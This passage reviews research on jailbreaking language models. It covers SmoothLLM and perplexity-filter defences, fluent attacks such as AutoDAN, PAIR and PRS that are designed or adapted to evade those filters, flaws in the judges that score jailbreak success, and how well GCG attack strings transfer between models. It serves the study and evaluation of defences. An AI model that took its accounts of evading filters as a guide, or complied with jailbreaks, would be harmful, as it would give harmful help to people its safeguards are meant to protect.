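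### Gibberish strings and readable prompts

Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of AdvBench requests against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2. SmoothLLM with character swaps and more than six copies of the prompt cut both rates to below 1%. Even two copies, with 10% of the characters swapped, cut them to about 14% and 3% while adding only one run of the model.

The claim about seven models is weaker than it sounds, because five of them were commercial models that the researchers attacked with strings built for Vicuna or Llama 2. Even with no defence, the Vicuna strings succeeded against Claude 1 and Claude 2 only 1.3% and 1.6% of the time, and the Llama 2 strings succeeded less than 1% of the time against both. For the headline chart, the researchers also ran thirty combinations of q and N and plotted the best result for each model. A fairer test would have chosen the settings on one set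 of requests and measured them on another, though this probably matters little for Vicuna and Llama 2, where several settings gave attack success rates below 1%.

The June 2024 revision added three attacks. Two, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, also append strings to a request, so they may share GCG's weakness. PAIR does not append a string, and the guarantee gives little reason to expect SmoothLLM to stop it. The table shows attack success rates in per cent on a newer set of harmful requests. SmoothLLM used ten copies and changed 5% of the characters in each.

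| Attack and defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, no defence | 58 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| GCG, perplexity filter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PAIR, no defence | 82 | 4 | 76 | 50 |
| PAIR, perplexity filter | 81 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 47 | 1 | 12 | 25 |

The perplexity filter did as well as SmoothLLM against GCG and used much less computation, yet the researchers described SmoothLLM as the state of the art for that attack. Against PAIR, SmoothLLM was clearly better than the filter on Vicuna and GPT-4, but it let through about half of the attacks that had worked without it. The researchers said they had designed it for attack strings, so any effect on PAIR was an added benefit. They took the PAIR prompts from a stored collection, and an attacker who refined prompts against SmoothLLM itself might well have done better.

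The random errors also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, Llama 2 scored 76.7% without the defence. With twenty copies and 5% of the characters changed, it scored 70.3% with patches and 64.3% with swaps, which gave the strongest results against GCG. Guessing would score 50%, so swaps removed nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. The researchers captioned the table of these scores as showing no significant trade-off.

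The revised SmoothLLM paper also tests a variant that sometimes answers the unaltered prompt, and reports that this restored performance on an instruction-following test without weakening the defence. The printed rule seems to be reversed, because it gives the model the original prompt when the altered copies have produced refusals, which would let a GCG string through.

### The adaptive test

Robey and colleagues called adaptive attacks the "gold standard" for evaluating a defence, and they tried one. GCG needs a gradient, which SmoothLLM's random changes and vote do not provide. They first tried to average GCG's loss over many altered copies of the prompt, the approach Athalye and colleagues had used against randomised image defences. This failed because changing a character can change how a text splits into tokens, so the copies had different lengths and their gradients did not line up.

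They then built a substitute for the defence that replaces whole tokens at random, which keeps the length constant. They used GCG against it to make 50 strings each for Vicuna and Llama 2, and tried these on the real SmoothLLM. They varied the share of characters changed and, in the first version of the paper, the number of copies, but every string came from the same attack, GCG, run against the same substitute. The strings did no better than ordinary GCG strings, and often did worse, and they concluded in the preprint that SmoothLLM was "not exploitable by GCG".

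An attacker who knows the defence can always use ordinary GCG strings instead, so an adaptive attack that does worse than those is probably a poor attack. The experiment was right to average over randomness, but it averaged over random token swaps rather than the typo-like character changes the defence makes. These disturb a string differently, and a string tuned to survive one may not survive the other. A search without gradients would have avoided the tokenisation problem. The researchers saw part of the gap and listed readable attacks, and attacks that build randomness into the search, as future work.

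### Other ways to alter a prompt

Within five months, all four had joined a larger team working on the problem of readable prompts. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* that changing characters gives only "moderate robustness" against attacks such as PAIR and can make harmless questions unintelligible. Their defence, SemanticSmooth, keeps the vote but has a language model alter each copy, for example by correcting the spelling, translating the text or summarising it. Correcting the spelling tends to rewrite a GCG string, while a summary may drop the fictional story that made a crime seem permissible. A small trained network chooses which alterations to use for each prompt.

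This makes the defence depend on a language model that an attacker can also try to manipulate. Kim and colleagues did this by getting ChatGPT to leave an attack string unchanged while paraphrasing. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, raise the same concern about several smoothing defences. Their own method adds random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model, and combines the results for each token of the answer. Cao, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, also supported their defence with a theoretical analysis. They reported that it cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to around 10% or less for both automatically generated and hand-written jailbreaks.

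Defences that randomly alter the prompt work only if the attack is easier to disrupt than the request. This is plausible when the attack is a string of gibberish attached to a plain question. In a readable jailbreak, the same sentences contain both the attack and the request, so changes mild enough to preserve a harmless user's meaning may also preserve the attacker's.

### From "provable guarantees" to "improved robustness"

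The claims in the SmoothLLM abstract became more modest over time. The first column below gives the wording of the 2023 NeurIPS workshop version, *SmoothLLM*, which makes the same main claims as the October preprint.

| Claim | 2023 | June 2024 revision | 2025 journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | "the first algorithm" against jailbreaks | "the first algorithm" | "an algorithm" |
| Robustness | success rates "below one percentage point" | "sets the state-of-the-art" | "offers improved robustness" |
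| Guarantee | "provable guarantees" | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Ordinary use | "avoids unnecessary conservatism" | "small, though non-negligible trade-off" | "small, though non-negligible trade-off" |
| Adaptive GCG | not mentioned | "resistant" | "resistant" |

SmoothLLM's claim to be first was doubtful from the start, since Alon and Kamfonas had posted their perplexity detector in August 2023. In *AI can write a wedding toast or summarize a paper*, a Penn Engineering article for the public, Robey said that "no algorithm has been shown to mitigate" the GCG threat. The June 2024 abstract repeated the claim, although that revision compared SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter from 2023. The journal version was the first to omit the claim.

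SmoothLLM took eight months to acknowledge that its defence harms ordinary performance. This was probably the most useful correction, because it affects anyone considering the defence. The revision that added it also dropped the guarantee from the abstract, but kept the theorem and its counting error. The paper never softened its claim about adaptive attacks, although it was among the least well supported. The abstracts alone do not show whether reviewers asked for the changes or the researchers made them unprompted.

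A claim about efficiency also survived in the main text. The 2023 abstract said the defence used "exponentially fewer queries" than attacks do. GCG runs the model about 256,000 times to find one string, and SmoothLLM typically runs it at most 20 times per prompt. At 20 copies the ratio is about 13,000, or four orders of magnitude, but the June 2024 text still put it at five to six. The comparison is also a poor one, because an attacker can find a string once and reuse it, while the defender has to run the extra copies on every prompt, and nearly all prompts are harmless.

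In February 2025, the survey *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* still repeated the claim that SmoothLLM reduces GCG's success rate to below 1%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, posted that September, reprinted the claims that SmoothLLM was the state of the art and that adaptive attacks were no stronger than ordinary ones. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's test of SmoothLLM's central assumption appeared in November 2025, 25 months after the SmoothLLM preprint. The test required a single graphics processor and two small open models, both available since 2023.

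## How the early filters changed what attackers tried to do

Fluent attacks are jailbreaks that read as ordinary language and so have low perplexity. They can get past both the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM. From late 2023, many researchers made fluency a goal for new attacks and tested them against the 2023 defences to show they had achieved it. It is less clear how much the filters caused this, because people were writing fluent jailbreaks before anyone proposed a filter.

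### The reasons attackers gave

In October 2023, a month after Jain and colleagues posted their baseline study, two teams released attacks called AutoDAN. The name refers to "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a family of hand-written jailbreaks from 2022 that ask a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) designed their *AutoDAN* to combine the automation of GCG with the natural wording of hand-written jailbreaks. GCG's output could be detected by "basic perplexity testing", for which they cited both 2023 filter papers, while hand-written jailbreaks took human effort. Their method automatically searches for variations on hand-written jailbreaks while keeping the text meaningful.

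Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in the other *AutoDAN*, responded more directly to the filter results. They thought it "may be too optimistic" to expect filters to deal with automatic attacks while companies blocked hand-written ones posted online. They built a search that writes readable text from scratch, and its prompts had lower perplexity than typical harmless ones. This was an early answer to Jain and colleagues' open question of whether anyone could build a much better search. Zhu and colleagues blamed the earlier failure on editing a string of fixed length. Changing one early word can alter the meaning of everything after it, so such edits rarely produce a readable sentence.

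Two months later, in *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) wanted an attack that ran automatically, needed no access to the model's internals and produced prompts with a natural meaning. They wanted natural meaning because meaningless strings were "easy to detect via perplexity filters", a point for which they cited Alon and Kamfonas. In July 2024, *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, stated that low-perplexity attacks had become "increasingly noteworthy" because many defences filtered out improbable prompts.

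Some researchers also treated the 2023 result as a general limit. Jain and colleagues had reported only that one search method could not find prompts that both had low perplexity and jailbroke the model. *Don't Say No* (2024), which itself presents an attack, extends this finding to string searches in general, at least against well-aligned models such as Llama 2, and calls unreadable prompts a "key drawback" of such attacks.

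Papers still presented evading the perplexity filter as an advantage in 2025. *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (2025) describes an extra step that favours low-perplexity candidates, so that defenders will not flag them as abnormal. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) states that stealth was not its focus, and its strings were still nonsense. It nevertheless reports that their perplexity was lower than that of GCG's strings, and that this helped them escape detection.

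### The customary tests

Researchers with a new attack also began to test it against the same few defences. The resilience section of *PAPILLON* (2024) covers Alon and Kamfonas's classifier and SmoothLLM. The classifier reduced the attack's success by less than 10% in nearly all cases. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* uses the perplexity filter, paraphrasing and SmoothLLM, which it calls "three commonly-used defenses". In March 2026, *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* used the perplexity filter, SmoothLLM and Llama Guard, a Meta classifier that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and called the three "representative". In May 2026, *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* added erase-and-check to these three.

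Researchers kept using the filter even when they turned to new kinds of target. *Stop Fixating on Prompts* (2026) is about attacks on agents, which are systems in which a language model plans and carries out tasks. In its results for two agents, the filter changed none of the six reported success rates by as much as one percentage point.

Researchers kept using older tests partly because dropping one would have meant losing the comparison with earlier papers that had used it. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) tests its attack against the perplexity filter, SmoothLLM and a method that edits the model, a set chosen to match the experiments in an earlier attack paper. *SafeAligner* (2024), which proposes a defence, compares its method with the perplexity filter, paraphrasing and retokenisation, and takes the filter's threshold from another defence paper.

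As late as October 2026, *Diagnose Before You Refine* included the perplexity filter in its tests of several fluent attacks, including PAIR. The table gives attack success rates in per cent from four of these papers, with a dash where no result was reported.

| Source | Target | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* | Llama 3 8B | 100 | 87 | 99 |
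| *Attention-Guided Reward* | three reasoning models | 96–98 | 96–98 | 75–85 |
| *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* | Llama 3 8B | 86 | almost unchanged | 95 |
| *Diagnose Before You Refine* (PAIR) | Qwen2.5-7B | 57 | 57 | – |

The usual way of setting the threshold made this outcome very likely. SafeAligner, like Jain and colleagues, sets it at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request. Such a filter lets through anything that reads as smoothly as those requests, and most of these attacks are designed to do so. The test can distinguish a fluent attack from GCG, but it is almost no help in judging which of two fluent attacks is better.

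*Attention-Guided Reward* nevertheless treats the unchanged success rate as evidence of "stealthiness", which it calls a key requirement for a practical attack. The result shows only that the prompts are not gibberish. A human reader, or a classifier trained to recognise harmful requests, might spot them at once.

The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), a team that included all four designers of SmoothLLM, introduced the PAIR attack in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. In the July 2024 version, PAIR lost much less of its success than GCG did to SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter, and they concluded that PAIR was significantly harder to defend against. But both defences exploit weaknesses of GCG's gibberish strings, so the comparison showed only that PAIR was harder to stop with those two defences.

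Other defences made far more difference than the perplexity filter. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, Llama Guard cut PAIR's success rate from 57% to 32% when it screened prompts and to 24% when it screened responses. The researchers' own output filter cut it to 3%, although a filter that strict may also block harmless answers. Much earlier, in July 2024, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* had reported that a fluent attack called BEAST raised the maximum perplexity of only 2 of 21 examples, and concluded that filtering by perplexity was "not a practical defense to use on its own".

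### Comparing attacks on equal terms

By 2025, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues could describe perplexity as "a de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy" in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They objected that researchers applied it unevenly. Some attacks had to be fluent and others did not, and teams measured perplexity with different language models, so their scores were not comparable. Their threat model applied the same constraint to every attack.

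Their constraint uses a bigram model, which is an N-gram model with N set to 2: it counts how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in ordinary text. They built it from about a trillion tokens of books, web pages, academic papers, forum posts and code. The probability of token b after token a is

P(b after a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

They add one to every pair's count, so that a pair missing from the data does not get a probability of zero. They then slide a window of eight tokens along the prompt. With P₁ to P₇ for the probabilities of the seven pairs in a window,

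window perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

Every window must score below 38,276, a limit that lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. If an ordinary pair has a probability of one in a thousand and a very odd pair one in a hundred million, a window with two odd pairs scores about 27,000 and passes. A third odd pair raises the score to about 139,000, and the filter blocks the prompt. The limit is lenient, because a model that gave each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary an equal chance would score every text at 32,000 and nothing would fail.

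In the threat model, the attacker has full access to the language model but can send only one message and cannot remove the developer's safety instructions. Boreiko and colleagues also counted the computation each attack used. They ran five attacks on ten open models, with 300 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. PRS is a random search for an attack string, which it places inside a long fixed template. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent. For the last column, the researchers adapted each attack to use only text that passes the filter.

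| Attack | Designed to be fluent | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | no | 89 | 82 |
| GCG | no | 28 | 24 |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues) | yes | 22 | 19 |
| PAIR | yes | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | yes | 10 | 10 |

The filter stopped nearly all GCG and PRS strings that the researchers had not adapted, so a static evaluation would have repeated the 2023 result. After adaptation, both attacks recovered most of their success and still beat all three fluent attacks on average. The filter still had some effect, lowering PRS's success on Llama 2 7B from 82% to 63%.

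Boreiko and colleagues conclude that searching for strings works better than having a language model write the prompt. The results for PRS strongly support this, but its template may account for part of its success. GCG, which has no template, beat AutoDAN on six of the ten models and lost on the other four. PAIR was also at a disadvantage because it doesn't use the full access that the threat model allows. Its low score is weak evidence of how it compares when an attacker can only send messages to a commercial service.

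The study also revisited the filters of 2023. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, PRS succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% of the time when adapted to a windowed filter like the one Jain and colleagues had tested. This contradicts the claim in *Don't Say No* that string searches cannot achieve both aims on Llama 2. The windowed filter made the attack require about seven times as much computation. Jain and colleagues had argued that such increases matter, whereas Boreiko and colleagues regard them as a source of false confidence. The extra computation is an obstacle for some attackers, but the filter falls far short of the near-total protection that the 2023 tests had suggested.

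Boreiko and colleagues write that the weak attacks in Jain and colleagues' 2023 study created "a false sense of security". The criticism applies better to later researchers who treated the result as settled than to Jain and colleagues.

A stricter limit would stop more attacks but also block more ordinary text. When the researchers allowed the filter to block 5% of ordinary text, they struggled to raise PRS's success rate above 25% on Llama 2 7B. Even under the lenient limit, the filter blocked 29% of HarmBench requests in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese or Korean. Because it checks only wording, it would probably block harmless questions in German, French and Finnish nearly as often. Boreiko and colleagues say that the filter generalises well across languages on average, which is hard to reconcile with the French and Finnish figures.

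### The 2026 audit

Pratap and colleagues examined the same defences from the point of view of someone choosing one. Their August 2026 audit covered six defences that screen or alter what a user sends. For each, they wrote down the assumption it relies on and predicted, before looking at the results, what they would see in the data if ordinary fluent jailbreaks broke that assumption. They collected 13,800 records from six open models, using some prompts of their own and others from public sources such as Reddit, Discord and GitHub.

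The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, as predicted. Erase-and-check also performed as predicted, with attacks succeeding 13.16% of the time whether it deleted a tenth, three-tenths or half of the prompt. Deleting more text should have exposed the harmful request if the attack sat in one stretch at the end. SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth did no better. The average attack success rate was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16% with SemanticSmooth. Four of the six models had refused all 100 single-message jailbreaks with no defence, so the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of defence.

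Pratap and colleagues also argue that a defence can make attacks more successful. With SmoothLLM, successful attacks on Phi-4 rose from 24 to 38 out of 100. They suggest that the typing errors SmoothLLM introduces disrupt the surface patterns the model has learned to refuse but leave the request intelligible. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* found a similar rise on Llama 3, so the effect may be real. But the audit by Pratap and colleagues compared 30 pairs of model and defence without correcting for the number of comparisons, and some differences this large could arise by chance. The measured rates are also noisy. For example, attack success against Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, which only blocks prompts and so cannot make a model more willing to comply.

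According to the audit, the perplexity filter's fault lay in how it was deployed, not in its design, and researchers can misapply the filter too. It detects gibberish, so it is the wrong tool for protecting a chatbot from role-play prompts. For the same reason, a researcher who demonstrates a role-play attack against it has chosen the wrong test.

### Whether the filters redirected research

The stated motives, the dates and the repeated tests all fit the view that the filters changed what attackers tried to do. The clearest case is Zhu and colleagues, who built their search to overcome a problem that Jain and colleagues had described weeks earlier. But the reasons given in a paper's introduction are weaker evidence than they appear. Anyone presenting a new attack has to say what was wrong with the old ones, and can conveniently cite a published filter that stops GCG, whatever first prompted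 the work.

Attempts to make attacks fluent and to detect unnatural text also predate the jailbreak filters. Hand-written jailbreaks were fluent from the start because people wrote them, and Liu and colleagues imitated them. Zhu and colleagues mention an automatic search by Jones and colleagues, from earlier in 2023, that included a perplexity term to make its output readable but produced only very short strings. *LinkPrompt* (2024), on attacks against language models that classify text, uses a perplexity filter inspired by ONION, a defence from 2020. Researchers in that related field had been trying to detect unnatural text, and to avoid detection, independently of the 2023 papers.

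PAIR is the best evidence that fluent attacks would have appeared even without the filter. Chao and colleagues posted it in October 2023, the same month as both AutoDANs. They complained that GCG needs access to a model's internals, takes hundreds of thousands of queries and produces strings that people cannot interpret, but they did not give the filter as a reason for building PAIR. On Vicuna, PAIR needed about ten queries per success, against 256,000 for GCG, and took about half a minute instead of nearly two hours. Anyone who wanted to test a commercial chatbot had good reason to build such a tool. PAIR gets a language model to write its prompts, so they are fluent whether or not anyone is trying to evade a filter. Mehrotra and colleagues did cite the filter, but they built on PAIR.

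Not everyone abandoned gibberish, since PRS and the attack in *A Closer Look* search for strings without requiring them to be readable. The filters therefore probably did not create fluent attacks as a line of research. They had a stronger effect on researchers who were already searching for strings automatically, some of whom added readability as a second goal, and on how researchers of all kinds justified and tested their attacks.

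Some of that effort went into beating the weaker of two published filters. Jain and colleagues had reported in 2023 that giving perplexity a small weight in GCG's objective got its strings past the whole-prompt filter almost every time, while the windowed filter was harder to pass. Attack designers often kept measuring average perplexity over the whole prompt. In 2025, *LatentBreak* tested existing attacks on Vicuna-13B against a filter with a ten-token window. The success rate of Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN fell from 89% to zero, and PAIR's fell from 66% to 19%. AutoDAN's long, fluent template had kept its average perplexity low despite less natural stretches.

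Boreiko and colleagues had found that their own windowed filter barely affected AutoDAN or PAIR. The results probably differ because the filter tested in *LatentBreak* was stricter. It used a full language model, which can detect oddities that counts of word pairs miss, and was allowed to block one harmless prompt in 200. That threshold is uncertain because it was set using 600 harmless prompts and so depended on the three that scored highest. Still, some perplexity defences worked against an attack that its designers had described as immune to them.

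The filters may have done more serious harm by encouraging researchers to dismiss attacks that looked unnatural. Boreiko and colleagues note that researchers often discard high-perplexity attacks as impractical. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the three fluent attacks each succeeded on at most 6% of requests, while PRS, adapted to the filter, succeeded on 96%. A developer who tested only the fluent attacks would have badly underestimated how vulnerable the model was.

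Evading the filter also did not help attacks get past other defences. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) describes attack strings that kept a two- to threefold lead over rival methods when a perplexity filter was in place. Their low perplexity gave them no advantage against defences that judge the meaning of a prompt, although using a varied set of strings still helped.

The work on fluent attacks was still valuable. NVIDIA recommends a perplexity check for production systems, according to Boreiko and colleagues, so it is useful to know what gets past one. Readable prompts also tend to work on more models. Of the PAIR prompts that had succeeded on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of the GCG prompts, though GCG did slightly better on GPT-3.5. Mehrotra and colleagues' attack succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with fewer than thirty queries on average, which made it a demanding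 test of a commercial model that outsiders could not inspect.

Researchers can also learn something about why jailbreaks work from fluent attacks, because people can read them. Zhu and colleagues' search started without any examples of jailbreaks but found several strategies that people already used in hand-written ones. This suggests that those strategies exploit real weaknesses in how developers train models to refuse, and are not just habits that jailbreak writers copied from one another.

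## How loose measures of success distorted attack and defence results

Nearly every success rate cited so far depends on the judge that labelled the responses. Zou and colleagues, Jain and colleagues and the SmoothLLM paper all used lists of refusal phrases. Other researchers later built stricter judges and found that the early ones had mostly made attacks look stronger than they were. The early judges could also make defences look stronger, because a defence got credit for stopping attacks that would have produced nothing useful.

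### Three kinds of judge

Phrase matching takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same response, but it doesn't check whether the response contains anything harmful. As the SmoothLLM tests showed, it can count a confused reply as a jailbreak. It also counts an apology followed by harmful instructions as a refusal, so it overstates the success of any defence that makes a model apologise more without changing what it writes next.

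Some researchers used toxicity filters instead. Mu points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) that these filters don't measure whether a jailbreak worked, since an abusive response may not answer the request and a dangerous one may be polite.

Later researchers increasingly used a capable language model to read the request and the response and give a verdict. Such a judge can detect an evasive answer, but it has its own biases. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which a judge based on GPT-4 often labelled one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with responses from other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding an apology to a response shifted language-model judges' preferences by up to 98%. A defence that adds apologies might therefore score well with both this kind of judge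 and a phrase list.

The third kind of judge is a classifier trained to recognise successful attacks. The best known, released with the HarmBench benchmark in 2024, is a version of Llama 2 13B that checks a response against a description of the harmful behaviour. Such a classifier gives reproducible results, but it may fail on responses unlike those in its training data. Nguyen and colleagues used another classifier to score DeepInception, an attack that hides a request inside layers of fiction. The classifier found no successes on any of three models, while a language-model judge found them in 37% of cases. Without human labels for those responses, it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

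Nguyen and colleagues found the largest difference between judges for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96% with phrase matching, 63% with the classifier and 2.7% with the language-model judge. It ranked first of eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read the final responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

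Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how judging errors affect a success rate. If c is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, and α the true success rate, then on average

measured rate = c × α + f × (1 − α)

In one example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each. Yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of harmful responses from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. For the second system, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. The second system looks more dangerous only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

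Errors of this size occur in practice. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which combines several evaluators, misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones. If a defence cut the true attack success rate from 50% to 10%, the measured rate would fall only from about 61% to 42%, and the defence would look much weaker than it is.

A judge that misses harmful responses can understate how often attacks succeed. The three-part judge used in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 examples but missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. False alarms were too rare to offset these misses, so its scores would tend to make models look safer than they are.

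### What StrongREJECT found

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) began *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* with a published attack they could not reproduce. Yong, Menghini and Bach had reported in 2023 that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, and had printed the opening of a response that seemed to give instructions for a bomb. Souly and colleagues collected three GPT-4 responses to the same request and read them in full. All three began much like the published excerpt but then gave only generic advice about planning a project. The printed evidence covers a single request, but the researchers describe the attack's outputs as generally vacuous or incoherent, and Nguyen and colleagues' later result for translation attacks is consistent with that description.

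According to Souly and colleagues, the human labellers in the original study counted any response that did not explicitly refuse as a success. Human labelling with such a loose definition leads to the same mistake as checking responses against a list of refusal phrases.

Their own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model three things about a response: whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two are ratings from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescale so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. Then

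score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If a vague reply does not refuse but rates 2 out of 5 on both scales, each rating becomes (2 − 1) / 4 = 0.25, and the StrongREJECT score is 1 × (0.25 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25. Phrase matching counts the same reply as a full success, so an attack that drew such a reply to every request would have a 100% success rate by that measure but an average StrongREJECT score of 0.25. Nguyen and colleagues count only scores above 0.5 as successes, so the attack's success rate would be zero under their rule.

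To compare judges, Souly and colleagues applied 17 jailbreaks to 60 requests and collected responses from four models. Five paid labellers rated how far each of 1,361 responses had been jailbroken, and the researchers took the median rating as the truth. In the table, average error is the judge's score minus the human score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rank agreement is the correlation between the judge's and the human rankings of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

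| Judge | Average error | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 asked to rate harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| The judge from the PAIR attack | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The phrase-matching method came from the SmoothLLM paper. It errs mainly by counting useless answers as successes, so its average error would shrink on a set with more genuine successes. The negative correlation on GPT-3.5 is a more serious problem, because it means phrase matching tended to rank the less harmful jailbreaks higher. Anyone who used it to choose a strong attack for testing a defence could easily have chosen a weak one.

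Souly and colleagues tested their own judge on requests from their own benchmark, which may have favoured it. The HarmBench classifier, built by other researchers, did almost as well.

### Compliant answers of poor quality

Souly and colleagues suspected that the older judges overstated success so badly because jailbreaks make models less capable as well as more willing. They could not tell these effects apart in an ordinary model's responses, so they ran two further experiments with 37 jailbreaks. In one, they applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers such requests even without a jailbreak. In the other, they applied them to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

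Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers to measure how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. They made models refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics and biology, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. In mathematics, all the jailbreaks they tested got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

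More capable models lose less of their capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. The most capable, Opus 4.6, lost very little with nearly all of them at maximum reasoning effort, although losses tended to persist on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Most of these jailbreaks do not get past the classifiers that now protect deployed models, but at least one attack does, with no meaningful loss of capability. Phrase matching may therefore exaggerate attack success less on today's models than it did in 2023, because a model that agrees to help is now more likely to give a good answer.

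Loose measures of success exaggerated the strength of particular attacks more than the general vulnerability of models. Souly and colleagues found that most of the 37 jailbreaks scored poorly with StrongREJECT, but picking the best one for each request gave average scores of at least 0.95 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Choosing the highest of 37 scores also favours responses that the judge mistakenly scored too high, so the true averages are probably somewhat lower.

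### How far GCG strings transfer

The title of Zou and colleagues' paper calls GCG attacks "universal and transferable", which are two separate claims. A universal string works on many requests, and a transferable one works on models it was not built for.

The success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4 came from trying up to four strings on each request, one of which joined the other three. The best of the three shorter strings alone succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 34.5% to GPT-4. For PaLM-2, the rate rose from 36.1% with one string to 66% with all four, and the researchers also checked eight responses to each prompt, so a request could have up to 32 chances. They reported all these figures, but a caption on the paper's second page describes "a single adversarial prompt that consistently circumvents the alignment" of commercial models. "Consistently" overstates the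 results, because these single strings failed on most requests to all three models.

Meade, Patel and Reddy, in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), tested transfer on 13 open models. They built three strings on each of the three combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models that Zou and colleagues had used, and they used Llama Guard as the judge. Some models comply with harmful requests even without a string, so the researchers reported the gain, the success rate with the string minus the rate without it.

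Six of the 13 models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had been safety-trained on preferences between alternative responses. On all six, the average gain was close to zero. Some strings transferred to models without this training, such as Koala-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, but not reliably. AutoDAN and BEAST, two attacks that use fluent text, did no better on the six safety-trained models.

Building strings on the preference-trained models themselves did not help much. Strings built on Llama 2 7B did not transfer to Llama 2 13B, and strings built on 13B did not transfer to 7B. Results could be poor even on the model the strings were built for, and three strings built on Llama 2 13B gained an average of 4 percentage points there. Meade and colleagues had let each search run for up to a day, and the searches averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in the original study.

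Meade and colleagues also repeated part of Zou and colleagues' experiment, using the same phrase list and 388 test requests and again reporting the best of three strings. Their results were similar for the models that both studies covered. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They therefore say that their results do not contradict the original ones, and attribute their different conclusion to the wider range of models they tested. Zou and colleagues had tested few open models with this kind of safety training, and had reported no transfer result for Llama 2 7B.

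The claim of universality held up better. Strings that worked on models trained only on example answers also worked on new requests, even on subjects far from those used to build the strings.

Meade and colleagues' results make transferred GCG strings a poor test of a defence on a preference-trained model, because stopping attacks that hardly work without the defence shows little about it. They do not claim that no transferable strings exist for the six models. As with the perplexity filter, a failed search is weak evidence of that, and some of their searches had not converged after 24 hours. Llama Guard can also flag a toxic response that has nothing to do with the request.

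### Noise in the rest of the test

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, audited the judge, which is the last step of an evaluation, and the steps before it, from choosing requests to running the attack.

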